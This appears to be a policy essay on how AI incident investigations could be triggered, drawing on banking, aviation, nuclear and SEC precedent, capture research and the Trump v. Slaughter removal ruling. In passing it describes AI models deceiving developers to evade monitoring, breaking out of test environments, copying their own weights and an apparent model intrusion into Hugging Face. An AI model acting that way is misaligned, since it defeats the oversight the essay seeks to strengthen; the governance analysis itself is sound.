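American banking law leaves regulators less choice. Congress passed the current rules in 1991, after regulators had let many failing savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the losses larger. Under the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title, regulators sort insured banks into five categories by their capital, roughly the owners' money that absorbs losses. The law's requirements become stricter as capital falls.

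| Category | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Undercapitalized | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and the regulator generally decides on the plan within 60 days |
| Significantly undercapitalized | The regulator takes at least one listed measure, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Within 90 days, the regulator appoints a receiver to take over the bank or documents why another action would be better |

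The 90-day rule handles discretion well because an official who wants to protect a bank has to keep putting that choice in writing. A regulator can decide against a receiver only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees. The decision expires after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, during the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered that category, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets strict conditions, including certification by the heads of the regulator and the FDIC that they don't expect the bank to fail.

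The law's weakness is that it measures capital, which tends to fall late because a bank can make bad loans for years before it has to record the losses. The GAO reviewed the system in 2011, after the financial crisis, and found that most banks that had fallen into the lower categories went on to fail, usually at a large cost to the insurance fund. It also found that other signs, such as a heavy concentration of loans in one sector, could have given earlier warning.

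More recently, Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalized until shortly before it failed in March 2023. Its regulatory capital didn't reflect large losses on its bonds, so none of the capital triggers had required anyone to act before depositors noticed the losses and withdrew $42 billion in a day.

Another trigger applies after a bank fails. If the failure costs the insurance fund more than a set amount, the inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank must investigate and explain within six months why the bank's problems led to the loss and how the agency had supervised the bank. The inquiry covers the regulator's own conduct, so the regulator has an obvious reason not to start it. An AI law could similarly require that a serious incident at a developer automatically trigger a review of what the AI agency had known and done.

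Congress has changed the cut-off for these reviews several times.

| When the loss occurred | Loss that requires a review |
|---|---|
| Before 2010 | More than $25 million or 2 percent of the bank's assets, whichever was greater |
| 2010 and 2011 | More than $200 million |
| 2012 and 2013 | More than $150 million |
| Since 2014 | More than $50 million |

Nearly 300 banks failed in 2009 and 2010, and the big increase came when inspectors general were struggling to keep up. The current law also raises the cut-off to $75 million for a year if an inspector general certifies to Congress that more than 30 expected failures would require reviews over the next year and that this would hinder the office's other work.

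Every six months, each inspector general also has to list the smaller failures, those with losses below the cut-off, say whether any has unusual features that deserve a full review, and explain any decision not to do one. This is a sensible answer to the common objection that, under a fixed threshold, a strange case just below the line may matter more than an ordinary one above it.

### Accident boards with more accidents than staff

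The NTSB investigates well over a thousand aviation accidents a year with a staff of about 400. It manages this by varying the effort it puts into each one. A team of specialists may spend a year or more on an airliner crash, while a single investigator may handle a small private plane accident largely by phone and from photographs. The board can also have the Federal Aviation Administration, the aviation regulator, collect the facts at the scene, but the board determines the probable cause either way.

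Outside aviation the duty is narrower. The board must investigate railroad accidents that kill someone or cause substantial property damage, but in 2018 Congress exempted most collisions at level crossings and accidents involving trespassers, unless the board chooses to investigate them. These accidents kill hundreds of people a year, often from similar causes, so the exemption probably did little harm. But it shows that a mandatory duty can shrink once someone has to fund it.

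An agency with a clear duty to investigate may still be slow. In 2021 the NTSB had more than 400 investigations that had been open for over two years, although it later cleared them. During the government shutdown of December 2018 and January 2019, the board sent most of its employees home, and investigators didn't travel to about twenty accidents they would otherwise have visited, even though the statute still required the board to investigate. Evidence can be lost during such delays as wreckage is moved and witnesses forget what they saw, and an AI developer's logs could disappear sooner.

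The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board has had more trouble. Congress created it in 1990 to investigate accidental chemical releases that kill or seriously injure someone or cause substantial property damage. It didn't begin operating until 1998, and its budget is only about $14 million a year. In 2008 GAO concluded that the board was not investigating all the accidents the law required it to. The board had been choosing among them, much as an agency without that duty would. For more than a year from 2020 it had only one member, and by 2022 it had a backlog of unfinished investigations that it didn't clear until the end of 2023. The Trump administration's budget for fiscal 2026 proposed closing the board.

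For most of its history the board also had no dependable way to learn about accidents, so it couldn't reliably tell when one met the cut-off that obliged it to act. The 1990 law required the board to make companies report accidents, but it didn't issue a reporting rule until 2020, after a federal judge ordered it to. Until then it relied heavily on news reports. Companies now have eight hours to report a serious release.

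Governments regulating AI have mostly started from the other end, by making companies report.

### Reports that start a clock for the developer

The table compares three laws and one bill, the FRONTIER Act.

| | What a developer must report | Deadline | First recipient | Must the recipient investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Theft of model weights or loss of control that kills or injures someone; harm from a catastrophic risk; some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | No, only review the report |
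| RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Apparently not |
| FRONTIER Act | The same events, but theft and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours; also 24 hours to law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | No, only review the report |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |

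All four require the developer to act promptly or by a deadline, but none clearly requires a government body to open an inquiry afterward. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary "shall review" each report from a developer. Reading a report and deciding that it needed no follow-up would probably satisfy that duty. Beginning in 2028, the Under Secretary would also have to send Congress an annual summary of the incidents, in anonymous and aggregated form. The summary might show that escapes were increasing, but not that the government had ignored a particular one.

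The bill treats reports from the public differently, and the Under Secretary "may" review them but doesn't have to. This seems backward, because a victim has less reason than the developer to play an incident down. A victim's report deserves at least the same treatment as the developer's. If Hugging Face had reported the July intrusion under the bill, the government could have left the report unread, even though Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did.

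The deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours begin when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so OpenAI's 72 hours would have begun around when it traced the intrusion to its test. A company that monitors its models badly will discover fewer incidents and have fewer deadlines to meet. The bill's 72-hour deadline for verifiers has a similar weakness.

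The bill partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A summary that reported no problems would at least give investigators a statement to compare with the logs later. Congress should extend the bill's ban on knowingly false statements to these confidential summaries, because the ban expressly covers only the public reports that developers publish when they release a model.

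SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also count deception only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. That exception is reasonable, because otherwise developers would have to report their own successful safety tests. But someone at the company has to decide whether the test was designed to provoke the model's behavior, and whether the added risk was "material".

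### What Europe means by a serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The main disagreement is over incidents that could have caused such harm but didn't. A narrow reading, which excludes them, fits the wording better, because "leads to" suggests that the harm must have happened. On that reading, a developer wouldn't have to report a model that broke out of its test environment but did no damage. The case for a broader reading rests on what the law ought to cover. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report incidents, and also to assess that risk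 and protect the model from theft. Given those other duties, it would be odd for the AI Office to hear about the danger only after a disaster.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets the deadline for a first report according to the type of incident.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
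| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A cybersecurity breach isn't one of the four results listed in the Act. A developer could therefore argue that only companies that signed the code have to report breaches. The AI Office could reply that a breach often leads indirectly to one of the listed results. For example, if a model reads personal data on someone else's servers, that may violate EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The Hugging Face intrusion might qualify under that reading, depending on what the models had access to.

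It's also unclear how far "indirectly" reaches. In draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems, published in September 2025, the Commission counted harm that results when a doctor relies on a system's mistaken analysis, even though the doctor makes the final decision. If the same approach applied to general-purpose models, developers might have to report a great deal of harm that people caused with a model's help. The definition also refers to an AI "system", while Article 55 regulates "models". A developer could argue that a model in a laboratory test isn't yet part of a system, although that would be harder to argue about a model that had tools and was attacking another company.

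The Act gives national authorities seven days to take appropriate measures after receiving a report about a high-risk system, but it has no equivalent for general-purpose models. The Commission could clarify the definition in guidance, but a duty to open inquiries would almost certainly require new legislation.

### False alarms and missing reports

Suppose developers file 100 incident reports a year and 10 of them hide a serious failure. A trigger based on the reports' contents flags 9 of those 10, but also 20 percent of the other 90. The agency must then open 27 inquiries, 18 of them needless.

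Now suppose that developers fear these inquiries and withhold a third of the reports that would have revealed a serious failure.

| | Every serious failure reported | A third of them withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Reports hiding a serious failure | 10 | About 7 |
| Serious failures the inquiries find | 9 | 6 |
| Needless inquiries | 18 | 18 |

Two needless inquiries for each useful one may be acceptable if the inquiries are small. If two investigators spent two weeks on each, all 27 would take 108 weeks of work, enough for a little over two full-time employees. If each inquiry took five people 45 days, the agency would need about seventeen employees. It therefore makes sense to require only a short first inquiry, with the power to demand records, and to let investigators expand it when they find something. The NRC and the NTSB both scale their investigations in this way.

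The withheld reports are a worse problem, and a better trigger can't solve it. Even a trigger that caught every reported serious failure would find only about 7 of the 10, because nobody would have reported the rest. A lower cut-off could make the problem worse by giving developers more reason to withhold reports.

Aviation has dealt with this partly by separating reports from punishment. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration usually doesn't impose a penalty, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Federal law also bars people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. An AI law could similarly limit penalties for failures that a developer reports promptly and honestly,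 and set much larger penalties for hiding them.

Penalties for hiding a failure only matter if someone might discover the failure, so the agency would need sources that developers don't control, such as reports from victims and cloud companies, audits, and protected whistleblowers. If a victim reported an intrusion by a model and the developer didn't report it by the deadline, that mismatch could itself trigger an investigation. This trigger would be one of the easier ones to administer, because a clerk could spot the mismatch by comparing two lists.

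### Where the discretion goes

Automatic rules only partly fulfil their supporters' hope that they will work even when officials would rather not act. People still have to classify events, set the cut-off and pay for the work.

Whether a threshold is met can depend on how incidents are counted. OpenAI's notices to 100 third parties, for example, could count as one incident with one cause, as 100 incidents, or as some number in between. If a law required an inquiry after five serious incidents in a year, some of these counts would trigger one and others would not. The NRC's unexplained "no" answers had a similar effect, since events that staff screen out are never assessed against the numerical thresholds.

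Officials can also change a threshold that is set in an agency's own rules. The NRC's thresholds for sending teams are in an internal directive and an inspection manual chapter, which the agency last revised in May 2025, according to a contents list from NRC (2026). In a related program, the NRC rates reactor problems by color, and "white" is the lowest rating that brings extra attention. Several white ratings together used to move a plant to a higher level of oversight, but the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records the commissioners' decision in January to end this. A plant with the same record as before can now get less scrutiny, and the change did not require a vote in Congress. The commissioners may have had good reasons, and they told staff to support any further cuts to inspections with data.

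Money can matter as much as a threshold's wording. In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes to its reactor inspections. Together with other recent and proposed changes, they cut the hours for routine inspections by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency attributes this to better performance by the industry, new technology, and directions from Congress and the president. Management Directive 8.3 didn't change, but inspectors may now have less time to follow up on events that don't get a special team. The NRC uses routine inspections to follow up on those events, which were more than 90 percent of the events in the audit.

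Still, neglect is easier to prove under automatic rules than under ordinary discretion. GAO could say that the Chemical Safety Board was failing to do its job because the law specified which accidents it had to investigate. Nobody could say the same of the SEC when it ignores a tip, because it has discretion over which tips to pursue. A clear duty also gives a judge a standard to apply, as in *Dunlop*, if someone has standing to sue.

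For AI, the statute should list a few events that investigators can verify without estimating a probability, such as a model entering an outside system without permission, the theft of model weights, or a model disabling its own monitoring. Each would require a short inquiry, whoever reported it. The agency could decline only in writing, and its decision would lapse after 90 days unless an official signed a new one, as happens with failing banks. The agency would keep a general power to investigate everything else, since the next serious failure may be one nobody anticipated.

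The statute should also fund the investigations it requires. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, and a similar fee on AI developers could rise with the number of inquiries the law required. Without such funding, an AI agency could end up like the Chemical Safety Board, with a legal duty to investigate every serious incident but enough staff to investigate only a few.

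## How each design holds up against industry influence

An agency may have too few investigators because of ordinary budget politics, but a company that fears an inquiry can also lobby to keep the agency understaffed. It can try to win over the officials who decide whether to investigate, offer jobs to their staff, or withhold the facts that would justify a case. It can also get the law written so that its accidents don't qualify for investigation.

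Industry efforts to influence an investigator amount to capture only if they lead to an outcome against the public interest, under the definition in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. An official who drops a case because the company's lawyers proved that nothing happened has not been captured, because the official has done the job properly.

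### Ways to keep a case closed

Lobbying an agency's leaders is easiest when one person can refuse a case, because the company has to persuade only that person. The prospect of a job in the industry influences staff lower down. A staff lawyer who hopes to join a developer in two years may prefer not to annoy it, even if nobody has made an improper offer.

A developer can control information without any help from government. If it keeps few logs or reports a model's escape as a configuration error, it may prevent an inquiry that everyone at the agency would have supported.

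Companies can influence a law's definitions years before an incident. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the industry had tried to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act and widen its exemption for open-source models. Narrow wording can help a company in every later case. Whatever the reasons for it, SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident meant that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face intrusion to California.

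Pressure from legislators is probably the hardest to detect. A committee chair can question an agency's budget or ask in a private call why its staff are bothering a large employer in the chair's district.

| Design | Channels left most open |
|---|---|
| One official decides | Lobbying and campaign donations |
| Agency staff decide | Job prospects and budget cuts |
| A board votes | Lobbying over appointments, and legislators' pressure on members |
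| A complaint forces a review | Control of information, through confidentiality agreements and fear of dismissal |
| Experts refer a case | Withheld evidence, the experts' ties to the industry, and lobbying of whoever receives the referral |
| A threshold starts the inquiry | Narrow definitions, unreported incidents and small budgets |

### Evidence from the SEC

Much of the research on capture in enforcement concerns the SEC, whose published cases can be matched with companies' donations and lobbying. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that companies and executives with long-term political connections through contributions and lobbying were less likely to face SEC enforcement actions, and received lower penalties when the SEC did prosecute. Contributions had more effect when they went to politicians well placed to pressure the SEC. Better management at the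 companies that donate would not easily explain that difference.

Yu and Yu (2011), in *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection*, combined lobbying expenses from 1998 to 2004 with Dyck, Morse and Zingales's sample of large corporate frauds detected in the same period. The sample covered 239 companies, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Do lobbying and campaign contributions help corporate fraudsters?* (2012). Companies that lobbied evaded detection for 117 days longer on average, and regulators were 38 percent less likely to detect them. A delay of almost four months could give an AI developer time to release another model.

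Neither study proves that companies bought protection. Politicians might restrain the SEC to serve voters, for example by protecting jobs at a large employer. Jonas Heese argues in *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) that earlier research on political influence neglected voters' interests. If he is right, limits on donations would remove only part of the political pressure on the SEC.

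Research on the revolving door, the movement of staff between agencies and private employers, partly contradicts the capture theory. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent left for private law firms. If they had gone easy on defendants to please future employers, their cases should have ended with lower damages, fewer criminal proceedings and fewer charges against chief executives.

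In cases with monetary damages, SEC lawyers who later left for law firms obtained higher damages, on average, than those who didn't. Lawyers who joined firms specializing in SEC defense had been especially aggressive. Damages were 28 percent higher when the lawyer's future firm was at the 75th percentile of specialization than when it was in the middle. A defense firm may well prefer to hire a lawyer who has shown how tough the SEC can be.

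Some outcomes, however, were weaker when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, near senior officials, or when they joined firms with many former SEC employees. The study also covers only what happened after the SEC filed a case. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former employees long before cases reached litigation.

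Future jobs might also affect staff in ways that damages don't measure. According to a ProMarket article, SEC lawyers don't move to the leading law firms that sue companies on behalf of investors, although the pay there can be comparable. An SEC lawyer considering private practice therefore has more reason to get to know the defense side. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judge the research on staff inconclusive and turn to the agency's senior officials, whom deHaan and colleagues didn't study.

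In *Is the SEC captured?*, Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017) examined an earlier stage, when SEC staff review companies' filings and send letters with questions. Politically connected companies were more likely to get these reviews, and their reviews covered more issues and involved more senior staff. If the agency were captured, one would expect these companies to get less scrutiny.

These results may be compatible with Correia's. Staff may examine prominent companies closely while the agency's leaders, who have to deal with Congress, hesitate to bring cases against them. Or the SEC may use letters as a substitute for enforcement that takes fewer resources. A review of a company's filings isn't an investigation, so the study can't show who would have received a subpoena.

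### Investigations that never opened

Published cases alone cannot show whether a regulator favors politically connected companies, because nobody knows the true number of violations. Suppose a regulator brings 10 cases against 1,000 connected companies and 20 against 1,000 others. If the connected companies committed 20 violations and the others 40, the regulator caught half in each group and favored neither. If each group committed 40, it caught a quarter of the connected companies' violations and half of the others'.

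Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because the SEC doesn't release data on those it investigated but never charged. Terrence Blackburne and colleagues obtained data on every investigation the agency closed from 2000 to 2017 for *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (2021). Companies had initially disclosed only 19 percent of them. The study concerned insiders' stock trades, not political influence, but similar data could show whether the SEC opened fewer investigations into connected companies, though it wouldn't include the tips that staff set aside.

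Inspections are easier to study because they leave a record even when nobody finds a violation. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer's *Flexing Muscle* (2005) compared the NRC's inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear plants with their parent companies' political spending. The largest spenders complied less well with the rules, but the NRC monitored them less. Gordon and Hafer argue that political spending signals a company's willingness to fight the agency. If they are right, a regulator may monitor a company less even when the company has done it no favors.

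Regulators may also face pressure from legislators. *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2020) found that companies received more favorable merger reviews if they were in the districts of powerful members of Congress who sat on committees overseeing antitrust regulators. The FTC conducts some of these reviews, so its AI investigations could face similar pressure.

Blackburne and colleagues needed nonpublic data just to see which investigations the SEC had opened. An AI agency could make its own record easier to study by logging every complaint, referral and incident report, along with whether it opened an investigation and why. Researchers could then compare how it treated similar reports from different companies.

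### AI companies' lobbying, campaigns and hiring

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, excluding anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |

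Most of the experts didn't think the industry had already captured US AI policy, though many worried about its influence. They said less about enforcement, probably because there were hardly any rules to enforce. One complained that Facebook had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements and that technology companies had broken old rules for years, and blamed this on enforcers' lack of understanding and capacity. Such inaction can look like capture even if no company has influenced anyone.

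The industry's political spending has since grown greatly. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts combined federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 61 percent from a year earlier. Meta spent another $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

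Two rival networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, dominated the industry's campaign spending. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

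The political networks Leading the Future and Public First got little for their spending. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a June congressional primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost.

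Money directed at officials with enforcement power matters more for investigations. *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (Moore, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and other companies developing AI had given more than $2 million to the Democratic and Republican attorneys general associations since the start of 2025. In May 2026, Elon Musk's xAI gave $25,000 to the Democratic association while California Attorney General Rob Bonta, a prominent member, was investigating the company over sexually explicit deepfakes.

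Attorneys general from both parties pursued OpenAI even though it had given $200,000 to the Democratic association and $75,000 to the Republican one. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to President Trump's political action committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The FTC, whose leaders Trump chose, still sent OpenAI a demand in October.

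This is encouraging, but AI companies were unpopular and the Hugging Face intrusion was famous. Donations might have more effect on an obscure case.

There is less evidence on staff movement. The same DeepLearning.AI article reports that Meta hired a former Trump adviser as president and vice chairman, and that OpenAI hired another to lead its global energy policy. In the other direction, Michael Kratsios had been an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, before he became the White House science adviser in 2025. These examples show that companies and governments recruit from the same circles, but not that anyone softened an investigation. There are still too few AI investigators for a study like that of deHaan and colleagues.

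Companies' influence over information may work differently in an investigation than in rulemaking. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 possible federal AI regulations and similar requests. Comments from businesses supplied less evidence than other comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. So companies don't seem to be overwhelming regulators with citations. A university can answer a company's public comment with its own study, but in an investigation it usually can't correct a misleading account of logs that only the company has.

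*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, maps the industry's influence through news coverage of major AI events. It identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are a reasonable source for cataloging tactics, but they overrepresent influence that journalists noticed and would seldom mention a quiet decision not to investigate.

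### Letting someone else act

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators and companies often do better by cooperating than by fighting over every violation. But a close relationship makes capture easier, so they proposed adding a public interest group as a third party. The group would see the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and have the same power to sue or prosecute. A company that won over the regulator would then gain much less, because the group could still act.

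For an AI investigation, the third party could have a smaller power, such as the right to force a review, as long as it can act without the regulator's permission. Requiring another person to approve an inquiry makes industry influence easier, because it gives the company one more chance to stop the inquiry.

The table is based on invented percentages. It assumes a company has a 30 percent chance of winning over any given decision-maker. In the middle column, its success with one doesn't affect its chances with the others. The last column includes a 10 percent chance that it wins over everyone at once, for example through a change in the political mood.

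| Who can open an inquiry | Chance the company blocks it, separate influence | Chance with some shared influence |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 30% | 30% |
| Three officials who must all approve | 66% | 58% |
| Any one of three officials | 3% | 11% |

Industry will find it much harder to block an investigation if three officials can each open one independently than if only one can, even if all three are subject to some of the same influence. The advantage is smaller if they all rely on the same donors or on the same employer for their next jobs.

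In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), Rachel Barkow argues that protecting agency heads from being fired at will isn't enough to shield a regulator from industry influence, and that Congress should pay more attention to less familiar features of an agency's design. One is funding from outside the annual budget process, which gives legislators less power to threaten the agency. Another is limits on officials' past and future jobs, which reduce the influence of industry employment. State enforcers can also act when a federal agency won't, and publishing useful data lets the public notice when an agency neglects its work.

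Each feature has a weakness. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve to keep it out of annual budget fights, but in 2025 it cut the maximum the Bureau can draw by nearly half. DeHaan and colleagues point out that closing the revolving door would probably force the SEC to pay more or accept weaker recruits. This problem would be worse for an AI agency, which needs scarce engineers. Barring employees from joining companies they recently investigated seems better than barring them from the whole industry.

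A company can capture the third party in Ayres and Braithwaite's design as well as the regulator, and this is a serious worry in AI. Influence through academia came up in ten of the interviews by Wei and colleagues. Academic researchers often rely on companies for funding and computing power, so a university group with the right to demand an inquiry might hesitate to use it against the company that supplies its computers.

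A third party may also have ties to the target's rival. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reported that a group called the Statehouse Fund launched a $500,000 campaign for Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, in August 2026. The group's money came from Public First Action, to which Anthropic had given $40 million since February. Jennings had helped decide whether Anthropic's competitor OpenAI could restructure. Anthropic says its donations can't be used to influence elections, and Jennings's campaign manager attributed the support to her stance on AI regulation. Nothing suggests that she treated OpenAI unfairly. But if her office investigated OpenAI now, the company could cite the group's spending as a reason to doubt her impartiality.

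Ayres and Braithwaite reply that the third party's position should be contestable. If a group became too friendly with the industry, its members could replace its leaders or a competing group could take over its role. This works best when several groups have separate funding, which may be hard to arrange in a field as small as AI safety. A public fund for designated groups would help, as would requiring them to disclose their donors.

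Rivalry between developers is less dangerous if the third party can only start an inquiry, because public investigators would still decide what to demand and whether anyone broke the law. A group funded by Anthropic could put OpenAI through a needless review, but it couldn't impose a penalty. The group's complaint might also be valid, even if it was made out of self-interest.

### A ranking by resistance to capture

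The ranking below orders the designs by how hard it would be for a company to stop a needed investigation from being opened. It doesn't consider how well each design protects against badly motivated investigations. It lists one national official and the state attorneys general separately.

| Rank | Design | Main reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many attorneys general | Any one of them can act | Some evidence: several pursued OpenAI in 2026 despite its donations |
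| 2 | Complaint that forces a review | Officials can't simply ignore it | Mostly argument; employees have exposed many frauds, but fear keeps others quiet |
| 3 | Automatic threshold | Officials have less discretion in each case | Mostly argument; nuclear and banking practice shows that definitions and late measurements weaken it |
| 4 | Agency staff | A company must influence people whose names it may not know | Some evidence, mainly from SEC cases already filed |
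| 5 | Expert referral | A refusal is more visible, but an official still decides | Argument; the Gujarat experiment supports independent payment of experts |
| 6 | Board majority | Members depend on politicians for appointments and budgets | Argument, with indirect support from Correia |
| 7 | One national official | A company needs to win over only one person | Argument |

The first-place ranking is the least certain of those based on evidence, because it relies on one unusual year. The fourth-place ranking has better data, but deHaan and colleagues measured how hard lawyers pressed their cases, not which cases they opened. Correia's results are consistent with pressure on commissioners, but they can't show whether commissioners or staff gave in.

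The details of a design could also change its rank. A complaint procedure without a deadline or outside review would fall below agency staff, since officials could leave complaints unanswered. A board that let any two of its five members open an inquiry would move up to about third, because a company would have to win over four members to block an inquiry.

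## What survives a change of government

A company that wants to stop an inquiry has to persuade the officials in charge, whereas a president can replace them. Since the summer of 2026, the law has allowed presidents to do so at almost every federal agency that might investigate an AI developer.

### The fired commissioners

When President Trump began his second term in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic commissioners and two Republicans. He named a new chair on his first day, and the old one, Lina Khan, left a few weeks later, as departing chairs usually do. That left two members from each party until March, when Trump fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. By statute, a president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump accused them of none of these, but told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's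 priorities.

Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts because the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld the same provision in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). That case arose after President Franklin Roosevelt fired a conservative commissioner.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled that precedent on June 29, 2026, by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. No president can do that alone, so other officers act on his behalf, and in Roberts's view they answer to him only if he can fire them. Roberts cited the First Congress, which treated the removal power as already the president's when it set up the first departments in 1789. He also relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), which concerned the firing of a postmaster.

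The 1935 Court had avoided applying *Myers* by describing the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts rejected both labels, writing that an agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* reports that the Justice Department had also pointed to the FTC's power to investigate possible violations.

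Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that the founders disagreed about it. Congress had also spent ninety years creating agencies on the assumption that *Humphrey's* was good law. She thought the rest of a commission's design depended on removal protection. A rule requiring members from both parties means little if a president can fire every member of the other party, and he could keep firing people until only the chair remained.

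The old protection provided only limited continuity, though. The Senate confirmed a third Republican commissioner in April 2025, so Trump's party would soon have controlled the FTC without any dismissals. Slaughter and Bedoya could have published dissents, but they could not have preserved Khan's priorities. The protection also covered Republican commissioners, who can now lose their jobs for opposing an inquiry that the White House wants.

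### The Federal Reserve and the lower ranks

On the same day, the Court made an exception for the central bank. In August 2025, Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Five justices held that Congress may protect the governors from dismissal without cause, and that a president must give a governor notice and a chance to respond before dismissing them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Cook kept her post while her case continued. The Court did not decide whether the alleged fraud would be sufficient cause.

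Roberts, who wrote both opinions, based the exception on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses kept largely outside the president's control. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for similar founding-era precedents when it considers other agencies. Such a precedent would be hard to find for an AI commission.

Congress can still create a five-member AI commission with seats for both parties, but it probably can't stop a new president from firing the other party's members on inauguration day. The decision matters less for the FRONTIER Act because its Under Secretary would be a political appointee inside the Commerce Department.

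The decision's effect on officials below the agency heads is less clear, including the senior staff who approve inquiries at some agencies. Since 1886 the Court has let Congress restrict the removal of "inferior officers", who exercise real authority under someone else's supervision. Civil service law also protects most career employees. In *Slaughter’s Silence*, Bednar (2026) argues that the decision is best read as leaving both groups' protections in place, because the case concerned only agency heads. But he notes that Roberts repeatedly wrote of the president's "subordinates", a broader word, and left out the reassurance about the civil service that Roberts had given in an earlier case. At oral argument, the government accepted that the logic of its position extended to inferior officers.

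Staff may become more cautious before any court settles the question. Bednar cites a recent survey in which 22.5 percent of federal employees felt confident they could report a suspected violation without retaliation. In 2024, 72 percent said they could do so without fear of reprisal. He blames the decline on the administration's wider treatment of the workforce, not on the ruling. An investigator who worries about being fired may not propose a case against a company the president likes, even without being told not to.

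| Official | Can the president dismiss them at will? |
|---|---|
| FTC commissioner | Yes |
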